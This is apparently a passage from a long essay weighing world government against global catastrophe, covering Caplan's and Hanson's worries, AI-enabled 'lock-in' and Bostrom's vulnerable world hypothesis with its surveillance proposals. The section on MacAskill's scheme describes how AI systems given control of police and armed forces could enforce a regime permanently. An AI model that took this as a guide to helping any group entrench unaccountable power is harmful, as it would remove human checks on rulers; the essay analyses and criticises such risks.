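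Caplan warned that people who call for unity against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". Totalitarian movements have always insisted that some terrible evil justifies great sacrifices, and fear of a global catastrophe could serve the same purpose. A totalitarian government would also protect people poorly against other disasters. Its officials are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Such a government can respond well once its leader takes a problem seriously, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, but its response depends on that one person's judgement.

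Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. If one country might use a new technology to conquer the rest, that is a reason to establish a democratic authority first. Caplan replied that a world government would begin democratically or not at all, because modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a technology to itself long enough to conquer the others. He feared that a democratic world government might later become totalitarian.

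Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on his blog at Econlib (2008). He would lower it to 3 per cent if cheap genetic tests for personality became available and parents could use them freely, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments regulated the tests extensively. He would put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

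These are guesses, as he admits, but they make his view easier to examine. They imply that he put the chance of the number of countries falling to one at no more than one in five, since a higher chance would by itself push his overall estimate above 5 per cent. Much of the jump from 0.1 to 25 per cent follows by definition, because a totalitarian government could hardly rule the whole world while the number of countries stayed the same. The jump is therefore weaker evidence against world government than it looks, and the important figure is the 25 per cent. His history helps to explain why a totalitarian world government might last, but he offers much less evidence about how often a democratic one would become totalitarian.

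### Decay without competitors

Hanson worries that a world government might fail without becoming cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that some systems improve with time while others decay. Life on Earth has accumulated innovations for billions of years, although every organism ages and dies. Industries with many competing firms keep improving, but older firms tend to grow more slowly than young ones.

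Software is his clearest example. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then breaks something else, so further changes take more work. Programmers can tidy the structure, but in the end they nearly always discard a large program and write a new one. Laws become entangled similarly. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganized in the sixth century, and Napoleon later drew on the result, but such reforms are rare.

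In all these cases, something new can replace what has decayed. A customer can buy another program, and a young firm can take business from an old one. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson asks, without answering, whether it would behave like an open industry or like a single ageing firm, and whether a simple government made of fairly independent parts would decay more slowly.

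These are analogies, and countries can reform themselves without being replaced. Britain has changed from a monarchy run by landowners into a democracy since 1700 without being conquered. But it had foreign rivals all that time, and fear of falling behind them was one reason to reform. In 2023 Hanson added a new study of premodern states, which found that they became more vulnerable with age. Those states had rivals too, so we cannot infer from the study how fast a government without rivals would decay.

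Decay would make permanent tyranny less likely, since a government that can no longer manage its affairs may lose power. It would also make the government worse at preventing catastrophe, which was the reason for having it. Kant similarly predicted that a universal despotism would end in anarchy. Hanson wrote in an earlier post on Overcoming Bias that a first world government would probably promise too much, make people worse off and lead many to vow "never again". He advised supporters to work on better ways of running large organizations before trying world government.

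Hanson later decided that an efficient world government might be worse. He has long advocated "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a futarchy whose goal is to please its residents and preserve itself for as long as possible. It might be very good at stopping rivals from emerging while its population lived in comfort but shrank toward extinction.

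### How a constitution could enforce itself

Work on artificial intelligence has changed this debate by suggesting how a government could avoid both succession and decay. Researchers call the result "lock-in". According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines it using Bostrom's concept, so that an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. A later definition by Riedel and two colleagues requires only that a wide range of possible futures shrinks to a much narrower one.

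MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe two ways rapid progress in AI could lead to a global government. One country or coalition might become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, a possibility that Caplan had dismissed. Or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to avoid racing one another and to get help managing dangerous inventions. Either way, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that government's constitution could last for an extremely long time.

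Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove that check. AI could also solve the problem of succession, because a regime could store a copy of a loyal system and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies.

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, gave a more detailed account in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. A government that wanted to preserve a constitution would first train an AI system to understand it and to want to enforce it. The government would then give the system control of the police and armed forces, or build military machines that obeyed the constitution and consulted the system when unsure. It would keep copies of the system in several places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all, and reload the original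 from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

The comparison is not very reassuring, because by 1791 Madison and Hamilton already disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank. A single AI system would give one answer to a new question, but it might be an answer that none of the founders would have accepted. The first step is also unreliable, because researchers cannot yet ensure that an AI system has exactly the goals they intend. If they got the goals slightly wrong, the safeguards that protect the constitution would also make the mistake hard to correct.

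A constitution can do lasting harm even if nobody intends tyranny. The American Constitution of 1787 protected slavery. If the founders had been able to enforce that version forever, it would have remained an obstacle to abolition.

A government would not need all of this technology from the beginning. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for ten years. They use those years to find a way to secure it for twenty more, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime had a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten, which total more than 10,000 years. It would still fall eventually. But if that chance halved with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

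No government has come close to making its rule permanent. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then comes to rest. Earlier rulers died, could not choose what their successors valued, and faced foreign rivals and unexpected inventions. He thinks new technology and a global concentration of power could remove all these causes of change. Such a regime might not need much terror, because it could design citizens who were happy to obey.

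### Federal powers, diversity and expiry dates

Supporters of world government can answer that its founders would know about these dangers and design it to limit them. The oldest proposal is to divide its powers. A federal authority might control nuclear weapons and leave schools, taxes and ordinary policing to its members, as Wendt suggested. This would reduce the harm its officials could do in normal times. It would help less if they tried to take more power, because members without comparable weapons could not stop them. Deudney's union avoids this problem by letting its members keep the means to rebuild their weapons, which also means it would not be a singleton.

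Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies. People could move between them and copy whatever worked, which would preserve some of the benefits of having many countries. It would also help with Hanson's problem, since a region with outdated laws could learn from one with better laws. But the diversity would depend on the goodwill of the central authority, and a government that turned bad would have a strong incentive to eliminate regions that exposed its failings.

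An expiry date would make the central authority temporary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if the first project to build human-level AI becomes a world government in practice. It suggests that several governments share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It also suggests that their agreement run for a fixed number of years, after which they would have to negotiate a new one. The satellite organization Intelsat began this way, with an interim agreement in 1964 that its members replaced in 1973.

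Intelsat had no army, but if a world government controlled all the major weapons when its term ended, nobody could make it step down. Even without bad intentions, temporary arrangements often become permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. MacAskill's method of enforcing a constitution could in principle solve the problem, because machines that reliably obeyed a constitution would also obey a clause dissolving the government on a set date. But this would require the same technology that makes permanent rule possible, and the founders would have to include the clause before anyone held that much power.

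MacAskill and Moorhouse see an opportunity to agree on limits to the winner's power before anyone knows which country will come out ahead. Until then, each country has a reason to accept such limits, because most would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling them all. A country that has already won no longer has that reason.

### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

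Someone who takes both dangers seriously has to compare them. Caplan accepts that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. Bostrom later wrote, in a passage that a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, that the strength of the case for global governance and surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that technology will otherwise devastate civilization. That covers only the benefit. Leaving other effects aside, a world government is worth its risk only if

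(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss from catastrophe) > (rise in the probability of lasting tyranny) × (loss from tyranny).

By Caplan's guesses, a world government would raise the probability of lasting tyranny over a thousand years by about 25 percentage points. This increase can be compared with the risk from nuclear war. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, and that one nuclear war in ten would end civilization for good. The chance of such a catastrophe is then 0.05 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over a thousand years. A world government that prevented every nuclear war would eliminate this risk.

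The loss from tyranny is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be even worse than extinction. A tyranny that lasted a few decades would be much less bad than either, so the research on lock-in matters here too. The table first treats the two losses as equal, then changes one or two assumptions at a time.

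| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One war in ten ends civilization; losses equal | 0.39 × 1 = 0.39 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | Yes |
| One war in twenty ends civilization | 0.22 × 1 = 0.22 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | No |
| One war in ten, but world government prevents only half of wars | 0.17 × 1 = 0.17 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | No |
| One war in ten, but tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe | 0.39 × 1 = 0.39 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 | No |
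| One war in twenty, but safeguards halve the risk of tyranny | 0.22 × 1 = 0.22 | 0.125 × 1 = 0.125 | Yes |

Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a factor of two, and changing one of them by that much is enough to reverse the verdict. The table also leaves out wars from which civilization would recover. If each of those were a fiftieth as bad as a war that ended civilization, they would add about 0.08 to the benefit in the second row and change that row's verdict to yes.

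The table also makes a world government look too good by comparing it with doing nothing. If Deudney's union cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, and one war in ten would still end civilization, the risk of civilization ending over a thousand years would be about 5 per cent. Replacing the union with a world state could then reduce the risk by at most 5 percentage points, which would not justify anything like a 25-point rise in the risk of tyranny unless tyranny were much less bad than catastrophe. Craig would reply that no such union could last for a thousand years, and the American precedent gives him some support.

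## The vulnerable world hypothesis, 2019

The comparison between catastrophe and tyranny would look different if a world government could prevent many disasters besides nuclear war. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers inventions that might be even harder to live with than nuclear weapons. Earlier writers had wanted an authority above states because they did not trust states with those weapons. Bostrom added that states cannot reliably control their own residents, and that some inventions could make this failure fatal.

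Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody has been especially careful. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

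### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

On 12 September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

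In this imagined history, Szilard tries to keep his discovery secret. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. He wins over Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The ban makes physicists curious, and some of them work out the reason for it. Any one of them could then reveal the secret. If a thousand people know it and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. Scientists in other countries would also make the discovery for themselves.

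Governments could then try to confiscate the materials. But civilization needs metal, and pieces of glass would lie around for years. Some people would build bombs out of hatred, for extortion or to see what would happen. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger returns once the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and electric current.

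The story is not evidence that such a technology exists. But nobody in 1933 knew that nuclear bombs would be hard to build, and no treaty or policy made them so.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then "sufficiently" left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

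That condition is his description of the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or protect what they share, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
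- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees a degree of anarchy inside states as well as among them, since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Punishment by Hobbes's sovereign works for ordinary crimes because society can survive the ones the police fail to stop. Punishment would not work if a single crime could kill a billion people.

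Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent was about 1.2 billion of the world's 7.7 billion people, according to *The Population of the World (2019)*. As a share of humanity, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. World output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. It fell by 2.7 per cent in 2020, during the Covid pandemic, and more than recovered the next year, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

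This threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it to mark the point at which a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to extreme measures. Someone who values living in a sovereign state, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. He also mentions a stricter version, in which the disaster is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but a disaster from which people could recover is a weaker reason to accept a risk of permanent tyranny.

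The word "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning, because the changes the world would need depend on the technology. One black ball might require a modest system of inspections, and another close control of everyone on Earth. So the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, or that only a world state could save it.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test because it has no deadline, so every year without a black ball is compatible with it. He also counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as technologies, which adds many more potential black balls.

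### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's classification depends on who would cause the devastation and why.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The standard example is "easy nukes". The easier a weapon is to make, the less damage each one has to do to devastate civilization. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

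In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with fairly normal motives are able to devastate civilization, and their situation gives them an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had instead been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and nuclear weapons so fragile that one explosion destroyed others far away, whichever side attacked first would have survived more or less intact. Each side would also have known that the other was considering a first strike.

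The real world may have come closer to this than Waltz's confidence in deterrence suggests. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom also notes that better sensors, drones and artificial intelligence are making small nuclear arsenals easier to destroy.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people, none of them necessarily powerful, each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the same emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. The problem would be worse if fossil fuels were cheaper, clean energy were harder to develop, and temperatures rose slowly at first and then shot up. People could cause such a disaster without wanting to,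 just by continuing to drive and heat their homes.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that people set off by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. But in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. If the calculations about the atmosphere had been wrong instead, everyone would have died.

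Bostrom does not think that igniting the atmosphere would clearly have been a Type-0 disaster. If the scientists had known of a 1 per cent risk, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and their rivalry with Germany would then have been partly to blame. In a pure Type-0 case, people would have taken the risk even if everyone had been cooperating. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the calculations for Castle Bravo did.

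### Why other remedies fall short

The definition of the hypothesis suggests four ways to escape devastation. People could stop developing technology, change the motives of those who would misuse it, police individuals much better, or govern relations between states much better. Bostrom argues that the first two would not give general protection, which leaves policing and governance.

Stopping all invention would require almost everyone in the world to give it up, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bombs easier to build. He also wants protective inventions to arrive before the dangerous ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This assumes that researchers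 can partly tell what they are about to find, so Bostrom adapts the urn by giving the balls different textures that hint at their colours. But the order of invention matters less if no good defence is possible, because a delay would only postpone the period of danger.

Changing people's motives would work better against some dangers than others. Only a few governments could launch a disarming nuclear strike, and the danger would shrink if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. While only specialists can use a new biological technique, laboratories could screen the people they hire. It is much harder to change the behaviour of billions. Suppose a harmful practice saves each person who adopts it a certain share of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world does so. Bostrom thinks savings of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Making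 people altruistic enough to hold out until the savings reached 2 per cent would help only if the savings were between 1 and 2 per cent.

The apocalyptic residual is an even harder problem. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He states the assumption behind this figure but doesn't show the calculation.

Let R be the number of people who would use the new weapon, and let N be the number who would have to succeed in order to devastate civilization. In a Type-1 vulnerability there are enough such people, so N is somewhere between 1 and R. Nobody knows where, because a new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, which means that N is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Halving R prevents devastation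 only if N is greater than R/2. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from R/2 to R is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The share of the risk that disappears is therefore

0.3 / log₁₀ R.

If R is 1,000, the possible values of N cover three orders of magnitude, and halving R reduces the risk by 10 per cent. If R is a million, they cover six, and halving R reduces the risk by 5 per cent. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the residual. One in a million would have been 7,700 people in 2019. Halving that number would reduce the risk by about 8 per cent, and even removing 99 per cent of them would only reduce it by about half. Bostrom and van der Merwe explain the point without mathematics in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument. In many cases one person would be enough, so having fewer of them does not help much.

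The result depends heavily on how N is distributed. If every whole number from 1 to R were equally likely, halving R would cut the risk in half. The calculation also measures only whether the world crosses the threshold for devastation. If each attacker could destroy one city, halving their number would save half the cities, which would matter a great deal even if the losses still counted as devastation.

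Bostrom also considers narrower measures. Censorship can delay a discovery, but other people may make it again. Governments can restrict rare materials but not common ones such as glass and batteries. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and one careful laboratory achieves little if less careful ones come after it. Each of these measures might stop a particular black ball, but Bostrom claims that none would work against black balls in general.

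### What policing and governance would each do

Preventive policing means monitoring people closely enough to stop a destructive act before it happens. It deals directly with the apocalyptic residual, but it does not help when governments have a reason to attack, and it may make war worse. Modern states fought the bloodiest wars in history partly because they were so good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

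Global governance deals with the incentives of states. Bostrom considers the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve once the world has an effective authority, because the authority could forbid all states to use the weapon. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear arms and send inspectors to check, or it could keep some weapons itself in case a state tried to rebuild. Russell and Craig wanted roughly these arrangements. But the solution is trivial only because Bostrom assumes the hard part, which is getting armed states to accept such an authority.

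Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to police its people almost perfectly, since a single lax country would endanger all the others. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of setting up an adequate system, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 14 per cent. Bostrom therefore thinks that some authority would have to compel the others. He compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

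| Vulnerability | Example | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy | "Easy nukes" | Needed | Needed if some states would not police their people well enough |
| Type-2a: powerful actors have reasons to use devastating force | "Safe first strike" | Does not solve the problem and may make it worse | Needed |
| Type-2b: many small harms add up | "Worse global warming" | Ordinary enforcement is enough, since states can punish polluters afterwards | Needed to make every state do its part |
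| Type-2b, when the harm spreads quickly | "Runaway mob", which kills anyone who refuses to join | Needed | Needed if some states would not act |
| Type-0: a hidden danger causes an accident | "Surprising strangelets" | Does not reveal the danger | Does not reveal the danger, but could stop reckless groups once someone has found it |

The entries for Type-0 are an inference, because Bostrom does not assign that type to either remedy. He claims only that policing and governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities. An authority that shared everyone else's mistaken belief that an experiment was safe would allow it to go ahead.

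Bostrom and van der Merwe also do not say which kind of global governance would be best. They equate global governance with a singleton, which could be a world government, a dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a system called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously sends encrypted sound and video to computers, which classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the computers pass the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated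 warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and cars.

The system includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names unless investigators need them, and both people and machines monitor the officers. In another version, the system would send an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forward it to the authorities only if at least 10 of them found it suspicious. Bostrom later told Spencer Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking (reposted by The Cognitive Revolution as *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*) that he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasize how Orwellian the device was.

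Bostrom wrote that if the price of monitoring fell to about 140 US dollars per person per year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that price, monitoring everyone in 2019 would have cost 1.08 trillion dollars. Whether this was under 1 per cent depends on how each country's output is converted into dollars. Market exchange rates use the price of the country's currency. Purchasing-power parity adjusts for differences in local prices and gives developing countries much more weight, as Callen points out in *Purchasing Power Parity*. The table uses IMF figures for output and, for 2026, the population projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

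| Year | Population | Cost at $140 each | Share of output at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 (projected) | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The claim was true in 2019 at purchasing-power parity but not at market rates, which would have required a price of about 115 dollars. Market rates suit cameras and computer chips, which cost about the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local officers. By 2026 the claim is true on both measures if the price is still 140 dollars after several years of inflation.

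The price is the weaker part of the claim. Bostrom assumes it and does not estimate what the tags, data storage and staff would cost. A world average also does not show who would have to pay. In Burundi, output per person in 2019 was less than 300 dollars at market rates, so 140 dollars would have been about half of it or more. Richer countries would have to pay for the system in poorer ones, because a gap in coverage anywhere could endanger everyone. Bostrom expects the system to recover its costs by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but this too depends on the system working as intended.

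Bostrom thinks people might accept such a system after terrorists had destroyed a few major cities. They might even support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such clear evidence of danger, governments might never be willing to act. Societies could also drift into near-total surveillance because each step was convenient.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

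Someone could accept everything so far and still prefer to wait until a black ball appears. Bostrom has two replies.

The first is that states are slow to cooperate even when the danger is obvious. Everyone understood the threat of nuclear war during the Cold War, and eliminating most of the weapons would have saved trillions of dollars, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions, and one country may change its mind while the others are still persuading another. Bostrom acknowledges a more encouraging case, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but that agreement did not require any great power to give up its means of defence.

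His other reply is that there may be very little warning. A leading laboratory might publish a result in *Science*, and within days a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. Governments would then have to impose strict control within days or even hours, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. The time available could even be negative, if people denied the danger or if experts could not explain it without teaching others how to cause it.

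Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a future government would only have to switch on. He quotes Julian Sanchez's 2013 warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could come under the control of people acting from panic, malice or too much faith in their own judgement. Keeping the system on standby would also save less money than it seems to, because if it had to work within hours, people would already need to own the tags and the monitoring stations would already need trained staff.

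Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed for a legitimate purpose. This resembles Deudney's plan for dividing control of nuclear weapons, and it has a similar weakness. Requiring more parties to agree makes the system harder to abuse, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will block an urgent search. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and fairly hard to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve one. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to build versions without the safeguards.

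Bostrom also argues that starting early could make totalitarianism less likely, because a careful project in a calm period might replace a worse one that frightened governments would rush through in a crisis. This is plausible if a crisis is coming anyway, but if no black ball ever appears, the careful project will only have added to the risk of totalitarianism.

In 2008, Caplan did not expect cameras to expose officials who secretly doubted a totalitarian regime. In the interview with Greenberg, however, Bostrom said that current AI could probably work out what everyone thinks of the government by analysing what they say and write. If he is right, worldwide surveillance would do more to preserve a tyranny than Caplan expected.

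### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Bostrom presented the idea in a TED talk in April 2019, before the final paper came out. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in an Oxford student newspaper, described the talk as an argument for mass surveillance. Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* similarly objected that critics had turned his analysis into a plan. The misreading is understandable, because in the paper's opening summary for policymakers Bostrom writes that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need real-time worldwide surveillance, without mentioning how dangerous such a system could be.

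Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He offers no overall verdict and says almost nothing about the opposing arguments, but he warns readers not to infer that those arguments are weak. He does acknowledge that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and that a world government could become a single point of failure.

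The argument also supports only certain powers. A government would need the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and a global authority would need the power to resolve disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. Neither power requires control of trade, schools or taxes. Bostrom and van der Merwe equate effective global governance with a singleton, which goes further than the argument supports, because a singleton in Bostrom's original sense could control taxation and the allocation of territory. But the argument does not require the authority to be legitimate, and one sufficiently dominant superpower would in theory be enough.

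Whether the added reason changes the overall verdict depends on how bad the devastation would be. In one of the earlier examples, a world government was not worth having because its expected benefit from preventing nuclear war was 0.22 and its expected cost from the risk of tyranny was 0.25. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of a black ball that a world government would stop, the benefit rises. A disaster a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny adds only about 0.02, which is too little to change the verdict. One that would end civilization for good adds nearly 0.2, which makes a world government worth having. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, covers both cases.

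In the later interview he said his instinct was to side with individuals against the state, but that on reflection he was agnostic about whether pervasive transparency would make the future better. He guessed that if there was a black ball, it would probably come from AI short of superintelligence, such as a tool for designing biological weapons.

For now, Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biology, governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, track dangerous materials, and strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that private buyers would not need their own machines. He cautions that such measures would cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

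## Is global surveillance necessary, and would it work?

Watching everyone on Earth would make sense only if small groups could one day devastate civilization and no milder measure would stop them. Bostrom left open whether small groups will ever have that power, and several critics dispute that milder measures would fail. Even people who accept both claims have to explain how a surveillance system could find a few plotters without also flagging millions of innocent people.

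### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Many people in the technology industry were then warning that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had seen no data series showing this trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a trend in the damage small groups do and had not found a strong one. On one index of lethality, weapons improve faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

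Kelly's claim is doubtful. In 2015 an airline pilot killed 149 other people by flying into a mountain, although an arsonist in a crowded ancient city might have killed as many. More importantly, Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a sudden break, which a trend would not predict. No one could have foreseen Hiroshima from a chart of the most powerful explosives before 1945. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

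Nielsen, a physicist, also points out that the energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly 50,000 dollars as electricity. The main obstacle for a terrorist is getting the plutonium or uranium. An easy route to catastrophe could exist even though it has never occurred in nature, because natural processes have tested only a tiny fraction of possible combinations, and only at random. A person who understands the chemistry can focus on the combinations most likely to be dangerous.

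A long safe record also gives only limited reassurance. Suppose people have drawn 500 million balls from Bostrom's urn without finding a black one. If every draw carries the same risk, that record rules out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, a risk above about 1 in 170 million per draw. But a risk of 1 in 170 million would still give the next 500 million draws a 95 per cent chance of including a black ball.

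Hanson's other objection is that extreme cases may make bad policy, just as lawyers say they make bad law. Anyone can answer an unlikely disaster caused by too little government with an unlikely disaster caused by too much, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other. This is a reason not to build a worldwide system now for an invention that nobody has described, but it is a weaker reason to ignore known dangers such as the sale of made-to-order DNA.

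### Who would do it, and with what

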